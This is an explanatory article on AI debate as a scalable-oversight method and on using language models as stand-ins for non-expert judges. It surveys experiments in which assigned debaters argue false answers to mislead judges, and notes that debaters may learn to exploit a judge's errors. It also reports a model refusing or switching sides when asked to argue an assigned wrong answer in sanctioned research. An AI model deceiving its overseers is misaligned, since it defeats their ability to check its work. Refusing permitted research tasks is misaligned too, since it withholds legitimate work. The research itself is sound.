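# Language models as stand-ins for non-expert human judges in AI debate experiments

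## What a judge does in a debate experiment, and why researchers want to automate it

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who could not settle the question alone picks an answer. The method is part of scalable oversight, a field that looks for ways to give a system accurate feedback when nobody can check its work directly. Most current language models learn partly from human ratings of their output, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the raters cannot tell a true answer from a plausible one, this training will favour plausible answers whether or not they are true. Debate adds an opposing model that benefits from showing the judge when a plausible answer is false.

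The researchers who proposed debate intended it for human judges. Many experiments use a language model instead, because people are slow and expensive. How much we can learn about human judges from a model's verdicts depends on what a judge contributes to a debate.

### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, set out the game in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two agents each answer a question, and they may give the same answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's win is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, telling the truth is the best way to win, and training that rewards winning should push agents towards honesty.

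Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers to show how a weak judge can referee strong players. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims there are 170 primes below 1,000 (there are 168). The judge has no time to test every number. But Alice must also state how many of her primes are below 500 and how many are above, and since her total is wrong, at least one of those figures must be wrong. Her opponent, Bob, names the half that contains the error. Alice splits that half, Bob points again, and after about ten rounds they are arguing over a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime. If Alice had told the truth from the start, Bob would have had no false figure to point at.

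Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, generalizes this. Suppose the judge is a procedure H that runs in polynomial time, which grows manageably with the size of the question q. Alone, H can answer only the comparatively easy questions in the class P. If one agent can supply a supporting argument x, H can settle questions in the class NP, which have the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts". If an opponent can then give any reply y, the form becomes "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts", which covers still harder questions. If the number of alternating turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play settles every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only a manageable amount of memory but may need an enormous amount of time.

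Irving and colleagues offered this as an analogy and described how it might fail. A judge who already believes a false statement may not change their mind, however good the rebuttal, and a debate may run past the point where anyone can follow it. They thought debate would work if judges were above some threshold of ability, but they did not know whether people are. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, pointed out that the honest debater in the original theory might have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, and they designed protocols in which a polynomial number is enough.

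The first experiment already had a very simple automated judge. Irving and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time. When two programs, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the judge's accuracy rose to 88.9%. They froze the judge before play began, because training it alongside the debaters would have required knowing the truth during the game. The later paper *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* gives some reason to be cautious about that increase. In its image experiments, debate barely beat a much simpler method, which pools the same judge's guesses over many random sets of pixels.

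### One debate, from question to verdict

Most later experiments give the debaters less freedom than the 2018 game did. The experimenters pose a question with two possible answers, one right and one wrong, and assign each debater an answer to defend, so one of them has to argue for something false. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used this setup with questions about science fiction stories, and people played every role in its main experiment. The debaters had the whole story, about 27,700 characters on average, while the judge had none of it.

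The judge began each session by reading the question and both answers and writing down an initial probability for each answer. The debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. Each statement could be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of quotations from the story, which the software highlighted so the judge knew they were verbatim. The judge read both statements, sent back comments or questions, and revised the probabilities. The judge could then stop or take a small penalty for another round. When the judge stopped, the current probabilities became the verdict.

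The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability the judge assigned to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1. A judge who continues twice and ends at 90% on one answer scores about −0.25 if that answer is right and about −3.4 if it is wrong. Confident mistakes lower the score far more than doubt does, so a judge does best by reporting honest beliefs. Each debater's score was log₂ of the judge's final probability for that debater's side.

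Experimenters tend to simplify the debate format when models play every part. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran three rounds by default and had the judge model read the finished transcript and pick an answer.

A judge that is right 90% of the time after a debate may have been right 90% of the time before it, so experimenters also measure blind accuracy, which is how often the judge is right when it sees the question and the answers but no arguments. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges' opening probabilities lay between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, so blind accuracy must have been close to 50%. After debates between people, judges were right 84% of the time. The debate gain, or accuracy after the debate minus blind accuracy, was therefore about 34 percentage points. The gain can also be negative. Kenton and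 colleagues found that on questions where no text was hidden from it, Gemini Pro 1.5, a Google model, did worse after reading debates between copies of itself than when it answered directly. Kenton and colleagues think this result reveals little about oversight, because the judge and debaters were equally capable.

Researchers also compare debate with consultancy to measure what the opponent adds. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer before the judge decides, and half the time the experimenters assign it the wrong answer. In Michael and colleagues' main experiment, the consultant was also a person. They devised consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which one unreliable expert addresses a rater who cannot check the facts. They doubled the consultant's character limits so that the judge could see as much argument per round as in a debate. Judges were 74% accurate, ten percentage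 points lower than in debate. Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat because the consultant is wrong half the time; a real model may well be right more often.

Researchers also rate the debaters with Elo scores, a system borrowed from chess that computes ratings from who beats whom. On the chess scale, a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games for each one lost. Kenton and colleagues sampled 512 pairings among five debaters and gave each debater separate ratings for defending correct and incorrect answers. All five rated higher when they had the correct answer, so defending the correct answer was an advantage with the judge they used. Because the judge decides every match, an Elo score measures only how persuasive a debater is to that judge. Kenton and colleagues noticed that their Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, lower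 than its general ability would suggest, and they speculated that the judges preferred text from their own model family.

### Sandwiching

Experimenters need to know the right answer to compute any of these figures, and the judge must not know it. But debate is meant for questions that nobody can answer. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed sandwiching as a way to practise for such questions. Researchers pick a task that a model does better than one group of people and worse than another, then look for a way for the less capable group to reproduce the more capable group's judgments. In one of Cotra's examples, expert software engineers train a model to write short functions, and people who cannot code then try to match the result. In another, people fluent in only one language try to match the supervision that bilingual people give to a translation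 model.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the idea into a procedure with an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, non-experts work with the model until they are convinced that it performs the task well. They may not ask the experts for help or consult anything the experts have written. The experts then grade the outcome. In the outer loop, researchers repeat the process with improved oversight techniques, hoping to find one that works on the first attempt, because no expert will be able to grade a model that outperforms them all. For their own trial, Bowman and colleagues used existing answer keys instead of experts, a shortcut that Kenton and colleagues later took too.

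That trial was small, with five people on each of two tasks and 100 questions per task. The participants used an unreliable chat assistant to answer specialised exam questions, or questions about a story that they had five minutes to look at. They beat the assistant by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. But the researchers excluded one participant from each group. Without the assistant, the person excluded from the exam task had scored 84%, against 57% for the others, and the person excluded from the story task had scored 89%, against 49%. Both had outperformed the assistant. Researchers cannot tell whether an oversight technique works if the people using it, or the models standing in for them, can already answer the questions.

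### Three jobs for an automated judge

Debate researchers want verdicts for several purposes, and human judges are a different sort of burden in each.

The most obvious purpose of a judge is to measure whether a protocol works. Michael and colleagues needed 19 people and seven months, from February to August 2023, to complete 413 sessions, and they paid their judges by the hour. Each person could judge only one question about any given story, since a debate gives away parts of the plot, whereas a model can judge every question with no memory of earlier debates. The design also changed during the study, as they added consultancy in June and AI debaters in July, and the pool of debaters changed over the months. Using model judges, Kenton and colleagues ran nine tasks with 128 questions each, across several protocols and four judge models, with about 5 million model calls. A well-funded group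 can still collect a few hundred human verdicts, so for measurement people can at least serve as a check. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used both kinds of judge and found the people more accurate than the models of the day under every protocol.

A researcher who is still writing the debaters' prompts needs fewer verdicts but needs them quickly, ideally the same afternoon. A small replication of Khan and colleagues' work, *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, ran 40 questions through each protocol with GPT-4 Turbo in every role. It took about four hours and cost around $60. Human judges have to be hired even for a pilot. *NYU Code Debates Update Postmortem* describes two pilots with five paid non-coders, who had the advantage of having worked on debate experiments before. Slow feedback may also distort results.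 When Michael and colleagues had GPT-4 argue in 2023, debate showed no benefit over consultancy, and they offered as one explanation that they had not worked on the prompt enough. Khan and colleagues did find a benefit with model debaters the following year, which Michael (2024), in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, attributes partly to appropriate prompting.

Training needs by far the most verdicts. A model in training plays debate after debate, and each verdict acts as a reward that makes the winning style of argument more likely next time. At the pace of the 2023 study, 10,000 human verdicts would take about fourteen years. Using more judges would be faster but cost more. Irving and colleagues foresaw the problem in 2018 and proposed training a model to predict the human verdict. The predictor would judge most debates, and researchers would check it by comparing its verdicts with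 a person's on the same debates. Irving and colleagues expected the predictor to need less data than the debaters because they assumed judging is easier than debating. Michael was less hopeful in his talk. He said models had turned out not to be very good at judging, and he thought that training by debate would probably need human feedback on the scale that companies already use for RLHF. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen and colleagues trained a model specifically to judge before they trained debaters to win.

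### Stand-in judges and supervisor judges

There are two different reasons to use a model as a judge. A stand-in judge replaces a human judge, and researchers use its verdicts to learn what a human would decide. A supervisor judge is meant to provide reward or oversight itself, rather than to imitate a human.

The word "judge" is ordinarily used both for a model that stands in for a human and for a model whose own decisions are the goal. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* defines the judge as whichever agent makes the final decision, whether a person, an AI system or a combination. But the research agenda Bowman describes in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* is debate between AIs with a human moderator, in the hope that a person will fully understand why the answer is correct. A model judge in that programme can only be a stand-in. Kenton and colleagues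 likewise call their judge models stand-ins for humans. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports the other kind of experiment, in which a weaker model labels a stronger model's answers to code and logic problems as correct or incorrect, and the purpose is to obtain those labels.

A model that produces rewards can serve as a stand-in for a human judge or as a supervisor, and the two roles have different standards for a good verdict. A supervisor should judge as accurately as possible, whereas a stand-in should fall for the same arguments that people do. The predictor that Irving and colleagues proposed would produce rewards constantly, but it would still be a stand-in because its verdicts would be judged by whether they matched a person's. If people judge 80% of debates correctly, a model that judges 95% correctly would be an excellent supervisor but a misleading stand-in, because it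 would make a protocol look safer than it would be with human judges.

Whether a finding settles a question therefore depends on why the researcher is using a model as the judge. Elasky and Nakasako tested weak judges on coding and reasoning tasks and found that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. In newer experiments with models as recent as Claude Opus 4.6, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate did better than consultancy, provided that the weaker judge was above a certain level of ability. A researcher who wants a model to serve as the supervisor can pick one above that level. But a researcher using the weaker model as a stand-in for people still has to find out whether people are above it, which is the question Irving and colleagues left open in 2018.

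## Why a judge that reasons well tends to know the answer

A debate experiment needs a judge who can follow an argument without already knowing which side is right. Such people are easy to find, because someone can be clever and still know nothing about surgery or computer code. Suitable models are harder to find, because a model that can follow a dispute about a piece of code can often work out for itself what the code does. A research group at New York University (NYU) started with human judges and later ran into this problem.

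### Judges who could not program

*NYU Code Debates Update Postmortem* describes a project that tested debate across a large gap in expertise. In most earlier experiments, the debaters could read a short story that the judge could not. The NYU group instead wanted judges who could see the same code as the debaters but not understand it, because people may one day have to oversee systems that understand things no human expert does.

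Each question showed a short Python function, an input, and two possible outputs, one correct and one made up by GPT-4. The judge had to decide which output the function would produce. The group ran both debates and consultancies. Judges could question the models and use a search engine.

One function counted the sentences in a text that begin with the word "I". The input was "Hello world", and the candidate outputs were 0 and 1. The consultant defending 1 claimed the text met the condition through an abstract, conceptual logic inside the function. The judge asked several times for a more concrete argument, got more talk of metaphor and interpretation, and chose 0.

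Five people who could not program each judged two debates and two consultancies, which gave ten verdicts per protocol. In the first pilot, the debaters were copies of GPT-4 Turbo and the questions came from HumanEval, a set of fairly easy programming exercises. The judges were right in 80% of debates and 100% of consultancies. The second pilot used much harder questions, from a set called APPS, and replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Accuracy was again 80% in debate, and 90% in consultancy.

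Consultancy therefore did better than debate in both pilots. The group did not count this against debate, because there were only ten verdicts and because they had included consultancy partly to check whether the experiment was valid. Debate is supposed to protect a supervisor from a system that can exploit the supervisor's ignorance. If the models in an experiment can do this, a lone consultant defending a wrong answer should often win. A judge who always believed the consultant would be right only half the time. If judges always recognize when the consultant is defending a wrong answer, an opponent has no deception left to expose, and the experiment cannot show whether debate helps.

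The judges' stated confidence also supports this. In the second pilot, they gave the correct answer an average probability of 87.5% when the consultant argued against it, and only 65.6% when the consultant argued for it. The overall average was 70%, so two of the ten consultants must have been defending a wrong answer. Neither can have persuaded the judge, since two probabilities that average 87.5% must both be at least 75%. The one mistaken verdict must therefore have come from a session in which the consultant was telling the truth. The pattern was very different in Khan and colleagues' 2024 study of debates about stories. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the judges in that study agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

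The NYU consultants and debaters were weak liars mainly because their developers had trained them not to lie. GPT-4 Turbo stayed vague when it had to defend a wrong answer, and one debater admitted that its answer was implausible. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if the prompt hinted at misleading anyone, so the group removed those instructions. It still refused on easy questions, or switched sides and argued for the correct answer. It refused less often on harder questions, but the debater defending the correct answer also made many more mistakes on those. The group also gave the model defending the wrong answer a record of the code's execution with false variable values, but this made little difference. They thought a model without this training might argue better, but they did not have a good one.

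The difficulty remains with newer models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They required each side to keep to a fixed line of argument because they were concerned that models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position.

Another problem is that a patient judge who does not know the answer at first may be able to work it out, because the code in a question contains nearly everything needed to answer it. One judge reported working through a computation step by step and arriving at one of the two answers. A judge cannot do this with questions about what happened in a story they have not read. Code questions are even less suitable for model judges, which can work through far more steps than a paid volunteer would and have been trained on a great deal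 of code.

The group said they had not tried an automated judge, which could have labelled data for training debaters or given quick feedback on prompts. They didn't try one because judging well is hard, and a model that does it better is also more likely to know the answers. The judge would have to simulate a smart person who knows nothing about programming, which they called "a pretty specific target".

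### How knowledge hides the effect of a debate

A small calculation shows how much a judge's knowledge matters. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and real judges are less tidy. Suppose every question has two possible answers. The judge knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest. Blind accuracy is then

k + (1 − k)/2.

After a debate, suppose the judge is still right about everything it knew and is now right on a share s of the other questions. Accuracy becomes k + (1 − k)s, so the debate gain is

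(1 − k)(s − 1/2).

If s is 0.7, debate raises a judge's chance of being right on a question it can't answer from 50% to 70%. A judge who knows 10% of the answers then goes from 55% to 73% accuracy, a gain of 18 points, while a judge who knows 90% goes from 95% to 97%, a gain of 2 points. Debate helps both judges equally on the questions they can't answer, but the second judge has far fewer of them. Even a perfect protocol (s = 1) could add only 5 points for the second judge.

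In principle, an experimenter could correct for this by estimating k from blind accuracy and dividing the gain by 1 − k to recover s − 1/2. But the division also magnifies errors, so when k is 0.9, an error of 2 points in the measured gain becomes an error of 20 points in s. The few questions that a knowledgeable judge cannot answer are also likely to be unusually hard, so the value of s on those questions may not apply to the questions that a non-expert cannot answer.

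Debate can also do harm. Let r be the share of known answers that the debate talks the judge out of. Accuracy after the debate is then

k(1 − r) + (1 − k)s,

and the gain shrinks by kr. For the judge who knows 90% of the answers, the gain disappears once r reaches about 2%, or one known answer in 45. For the judge who knows 10%, the gain is still 8 points even if the debate overturns every answer that judge knew. An experiment with a knowledgeable judge can therefore show debate doing damage when the same debates would help an ignorant one.

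Carro and colleagues report figures that fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85.3% of the time before reading debates and 78.9% afterwards, though the drop was not statistically significant. A blind accuracy of 85.3% corresponds to a k of about 0.71. If the model was still guessing on everything else after the debates, it must have given up about 9% of the answers it knew. If s was 0.7, the share was about 17%. The people in the same study were right 41.3% of the time before reading debates, which is worse than guessing. The formula cannot produce that figure for any k between 0 and 1, because it treats everyone who does not know an answer as undecided, when some of them are confident and wrong.

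### Solving and judging

The formula also assumes that an experimenter can lower the judge's knowledge, k, without changing its judgement, s. Research on models that grade answers outside debate suggests that the two are hard to separate.

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had experts mark 1,200 model answers, mostly to business and finance questions written by financial professionals. Five models then acted as judges. In one task, the judge chose between an answer the experts had marked correct and one they had marked incorrect, much as a debate judge does. The researchers measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. GPT-4o scored 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.30 on questions it had got wrong. Phi-4, a smaller model from Microsoft, scored 0.67 and −0.08.

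GPT-4o's scores rose to 0.92 and 0.83 when it could see a correct answer written by a person. So it could compare answers quite well once it had a reliable one to compare them with. Seeing its own earlier answer lowered its score from 0.30 to 0.16 on the questions it had got wrong.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. The judges tended to write their own solution and compare the submitted one with it. When a judge wrongly rejected a correct solution to a hard problem, its reasoning contained a mistake in its own solution 39.1% of the time. A judge that works this way forms an opinion about the answer before it weighs any debater's argument.

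Better solvers were better judges overall. On problems of medium difficulty, judging accuracy rose almost in a straight line with solving ability, but on hard problems it hardly rose, and in mathematics it levelled off at around 65%. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a later study, found a similar link when a model compared two repairs of a faulty answer, one made with a user's feedback and one without. The judge preferred the repair made with feedback 87.7% of the time on questions where it could fix the fault without feedback, and 72.2% of the time where it needed it.

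None of these studies staged a debate, so the judges had no opponent to point out the false step. A good rebuttal might give a judge some of the help that GPT-4o got from the expert's answer, which is roughly what debate's supporters hope for. But the judges in Krumdick and colleagues' study could trust the answer they were given, whereas a debate judge can't trust either debater.

Asking the judge to set its knowledge aside may not be enough either. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), researchers gave model judges an altered reference answer to grade against, and the judges often graded by their own knowledge when the two conflicted. The problem almost vanished when the altered answer matched the judge's own belief, which indicates that the judges could follow the grading procedure. *Task Matters* (2025) reports the same tendency in GPT-4o, based on 50 examples, and its results for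 GPT-5.2 suggest that stronger models may be more prone to it.

### People also answer from what they know

Human judges can spoil an experiment in the same way. Bowman and colleagues thought the participants in their 2022 trial outperformed the chat assistant partly by cross-examining it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias*, a shorter version of the 2025 paper, and found a less impressive explanation for some of the improvement.

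On the specialised exam questions, participants who answered correctly had sent the assistant fewer messages (4.5 on average) than those who answered incorrectly (5.6). Participants did best on the questions where they sent no messages. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people gave their own answer if they knew it and otherwise went along with the assistant. They found no such pattern in the task about stories, where participants had so little time to read that they seldom knew the answer and could not have relied on this strategy.

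A person can score well by answering the questions they know and copying an assistant on the rest, without checking anything. As an invented example, suppose a person taking an exam with four options per question knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest, for a score of about 55%. The assistant is right 70% of the time, both overall and on the questions the person cannot answer. If the person copies the assistant on those questions, they score 40% plus 70% of the remaining 60%, which is 82%. That is higher than either would score alone, but the person catches none of the assistant's mistakes on the questions where they needed help. If the assistant improves to 95%, the combined score rises to 97%, and 57 of those 97 percentage points come from copying it.

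The evidence for this account is indirect. Hard questions lead to longer conversations and more wrong answers, so the message counts alone cannot show that cross-examination was useless. Recchia and colleagues say only that the strategy may explain some of the gains, but their experiments support this suggestion. They chose questions that participants were unlikely to be able to answer, which removes the part of the strategy that depends on knowledge. In the first experiment, GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time, and people talking to it were right 69% of the time. Another group, who also read a short argument for each side, were right 73% of the time, not significantly different from the model's score.

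In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered questions about law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. GPT-4 also gave half of them research suggestions. The two groups were right 73% and 74% of the time, while GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. After their research, participants had become more confident in GPT-4's answers even where those answers were wrong. The two experiments show that a protocol's result can depend heavily on how many of the answers its human judges already know, but they show little about whether debate would have helped, because neither tested a debate with several rounds.

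### Too strong and too weak

Researchers therefore cannot simply pick the best available model as their judge. If the judge already knows nearly all the answers, the protocol can make little difference. They could keep only the questions that the judge gets wrong or is unsure about, but if the judge is nearly as capable as the debaters, the debaters will often get those questions wrong too. The debater assigned the correct answer then cannot defend it properly. The NYU group had a similar problem when it moved to harder questions, even though its judges were people.

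Picking a very weak model does not solve the problem. In the 2018 example about prime numbers, a judge who could not add would have been unable to use the honest debater's best move. In the formula, s falls towards 1/2 as the judge becomes less able to follow the debate, and it can fall below 1/2 if the liar is more persuasive. A judge that knows few of the answers but learns almost nothing from the debates (k = 0.05, s = 0.52) gains 1.9 points from debate, almost the same as a judge that learns more from debates but already knows most of the answers (k = 0.9, s = 0.7).

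Blind accuracy distinguishes these two judges (52.5% and 95%), but it doesn't explain why the weak judge gained so little. The protocol may be bad, or the judge may have been unable to use it. To find out which, an experimenter would have to show the same debates to a judge who reasons better but knows no more, and nobody has such a judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate improved on consultancy only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims.

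The lower limit also moves as debaters improve. Zhou and colleagues found that judges missed more of the errors in solutions from stronger models. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions from a small Llama model but only 17% of those from the newer Qwen3-32B. The weaker models tended to make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, while the stronger ones built consistent arguments on an early mistake. Several of the NYU judges explained their verdicts by pointing to contradictions in a debater's writing. A judge who relies on such contradictions may do badly once debaters improve.

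### Being right and deciding as a non-expert would

Even if a researcher finds a model between these limits, whether it can replace a human judge depends on its fidelity, meaning how often it gives the verdict that non-experts would give after reading the same debate. The model's accuracy does not measure this.

A model can be as accurate as non-experts without giving the same answers. Suppose both are right in 80 of 100 two-answer debates. If the model errs on the same 20 debates as the non-experts, it agrees with them every time. If it errs on 20 different debates, it agrees with them only 60 times, and if its errors are unrelated to theirs, about 68 times. A model that is right 95 times can agree with them at most 85 times, because it must be right in at least 15 of the debates they got wrong. Once a model is as accurate as the non-experts, making it more accurate lowers the highest agreement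 it can reach.

How closely a stand-in judge must match non-expert people depends on its purpose. To find out whether debate works better than consultancy for people, a researcher needs a model whose accuracy changes between the two protocols by about as much as people's does. The model could be somewhat too accurate in both and still rank the protocols correctly. Choosing prompts or training debaters requires a closer match, because these methods favour whichever arguments win. If the model and the non-experts make different mistakes, the debaters will learn to exploit the model's mistakes, and the researcher will not discover which false arguments would have persuaded people.

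A judge used for actual supervision needs to be accurate, so developers have no reason to reduce its knowledge. In the formula, the judge reaches a correct verdict with probability 1 − r when it knows the answer and with probability s when it doesn't. Extra knowledge makes the judge more accurate as long as 1 − r is larger than s. If s is 0.7, that holds as long as debaters talk the judge out of less than 30% of the answers it knows.

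They do have a reason to test the supervisor on questions it cannot answer, because it will matter most on problems that nobody can yet solve. On those problems k is close to zero, so the supervisor's accuracy is close to s. A supervisor that knows 90% of the answers on a test and scores 97% may be right only 70% of the time on those problems.

Developers also face both standards when they build a supervisor. In *research update rl on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, a language model judges the debates, and the researchers assume that its developers have taken care to align it, for example by fine-tuning it to agree with human judgements on a small collection of transcripts. Developers can then check the supervisor against those judgements when they have no answer key. But the fine-tuning also trains the supervisor to repeat the human judges' mistakes, unless the developers include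 only debates that people judged correctly, which requires questions whose answers they already know.

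## Hiding evidence from the judge

A researcher can use a judge that reasons well but withhold the material it needs to answer the question. If the answer depends on a story that only the debaters can read, even a very capable judge has to rely on them. This information gap gives the debaters an advantage that doesn't depend on greater ability. In the formula above, hiding the story should bring k close to zero without lowering s.

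### The QuALITY reading task

Most experiments of this kind use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The question writers read the whole story. Two other groups then answered the questions, one with unlimited time and one with only 45 seconds to look at the text. Debate researchers choose questions that the first group got right and most of the second group got wrong, so skimming is little help. They keep two of each question's four options, the correct one and the wrong one that careful readers found most tempting.

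The debate then runs much as in Michael and colleagues' study, where only the debaters see the story and they may quote from it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, the study by Khan and colleagues, a program checked whether each quotation exactly matched text in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It labelled each quotation as verified or unverified, and the researchers told the judge to trust only verified ones. Model judges sometimes relied on unverified quotations anyway.

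Without this check, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge could not tell. But the check only shows that the quoted words are in the text. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) gives an example about an alien ship that wants to deliver its passengers unharmed. The correct answer is that it is taking them to its masters, and the wrong answer is that it is taking them to bounty hunters. Both sides quoted the same line, in which the ship begs a passenger not to hurt himself because its masters would be displeased. One side claimed that these masters were probably bounty hunters. The other correctly replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but no quotation can prove that.

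### Early experiments with human judges

The first experiments on this task found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues gave the judges, 194 online workers, only 90 seconds with the story. Some workers saw only the story, some also saw short extracts that writers had picked to support each answer, and some saw an argument for each answer as well. Workers were most accurate with the extracts and no arguments, and least accurate with the story alone.

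The arguments in that study did not respond to each other, so the group added a round of rebuttals in the two-turn study. Sixteen judges had up to five minutes for each decision. They chose the correct answer 74.8% of the time with only the story and extracts, 72.8% when they also saw arguments, and 72.2% after the rebuttals. Parrish and colleagues found that the arguments did not significantly affect accuracy.

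Michael and colleagues got the better result described earlier (84% accuracy in debate, 74% in consultancy) with a different design. They hid the story completely, let judges question the debaters, and recruited most of their participants from a university debating team. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time.

The studies used different baselines, which helps reconcile their findings. Parrish and colleagues measured what arguments add once the judge has extracts from both sides. Michael and colleagues measured what an opponent adds to a single expert, who can leave out any passage that would show their answer is wrong. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. If much of the value of a debate comes from seeing both sides' evidence, the judges in the earlier studies already had that benefit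 before they read any arguments.

### Khan and colleagues' human and model judges

Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with models and used both people and models as judges. In the main comparison, two copies of GPT-4 Turbo debated for three rounds. Debaters could use up to 150 words per statement, and consultants up to 300. The researchers selected 21 human judges from 30 recruits for the quality of their explanations and their agreement with one another. The model judge in the table is also GPT-4 Turbo.

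| What the judge had | Human judges | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only (blind accuracy) | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| The whole story | 89% (readers in the original QuALITY study) | 92.5% |

Both human and model judges were 28 percentage points more accurate with debate than when judging blind, but some of the human gain may reflect a difference in question difficulty. The researchers measured human blind accuracy in a separate experiment on 24 questions, while the debates used 47 other questions. The comparison between debate and consultancy does not have this problem.

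Letting human judges question the debaters made no difference to the judges' accuracy. When they judged a debate wrongly, the most common cause, in 67% of cases, was that the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotations. The model judges favoured longer arguments, and their verdicts could change when the two answers swapped places, so the researchers limited the length of statements and had the models judge each debate in both orders. A model can also learn to judge this task better. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* reports that accuracy rose from 73% to 78% while Anthropic trained its own judge and debaters.

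Khan and colleagues also studied what happens when debaters become more persuasive. Their main method was best-of-N, in which a debater writes N versions of its next statement and the researchers keep the most convincing one. They showed each version to a copy of GPT-4 Turbo that had not seen the story, next to a placeholder from the opponent that simply claimed to be right, and kept the version that made this model most likely to pick the debater's answer. This didn't require knowing which answer was correct. Gains levelled off at about 16 versions. The researchers also had a critic model read the story and suggest improvements, but this helped less than best-of-N.

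They then ran a tournament between 20 debaters, built from four base models with different amounts of this selection, and gave each debater an Elo score. Each debater also argued against a copy of itself on a separate set of 400 questions, and GPT-4 Turbo judged more accurately when the debater had a higher score. Persuasiveness helped debaters with the correct answer more than it helped their opponents. In consultancy, more persuasion made the judge less accurate. Human judges also did worse with two weaker debaters, based on GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1, than with GPT-4 Turbo as the debater.

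This result is encouraging for debate, but it may depend on the quotations being checked. Stronger debaters used more verified quotations and fewer invented ones, so the Elo score partly measured accurate quoting. On a question with no text to quote, a more persuasive debater might just be better at sounding right.

### How knowledge gets in anyway

Hiding a story from a model works only if the model has not already read it. The QuALITY stories come from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of public-domain books, and Michael and colleagues thought GPT-4 had probably seen them in training. This was harmless in their study because GPT-4 served only as a debater, but they warned that it could be a problem for anyone using a model as the judge. A judge may also guess the answer without reading the story, for example if one option sounds more like something that would happen in science fiction.

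Blind accuracy can reveal whether a judge remembers answers and whether some options are guessable. GPT-4 Turbo scored 48%, about what guessing between two answers would give, so it can't have remembered many of them from the question alone. With only 47 questions, though, chance alone would typically move this figure by about 7 points. Human judges scored 60%, which suggests that some options were guessable. If everyone guessed the same five questions correctly and chose at random on the other 19, blind accuracy would be about 60%.

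These figures apply only to the judges that Khan and colleagues tested. QuALITY's questions and answers are public, so a newer model may have trained on the answers as well as the stories. A researcher who wants to use a newer model as the judge would have to measure its blind accuracy.

Even then, a low figure would not rule out memory, because a model that fails to recognise a story from a single question may recognise it once the debaters quote from it. A researcher could test for this by giving the judge quotations from a debate and asking about a part of the story that neither debater mentioned.

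The debaters can give away the answer too. Michael and colleagues noticed that dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so they showed the judge both statements only when both were ready. Khan and colleagues recommend giving both debaters the same instructions, partly because a different prompt could change the dishonest debater's style in ways the judge would notice. The NYU group found that models may also concede when they have to defend a wrong answer. In Michael and colleagues' consultancies with GPT-4, judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74% when it defended the right one. Measuring blind accuracy doesn't reveal any of these problems, because a blind judge never sees what the debaters write.

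### Taking away the judge's calculator

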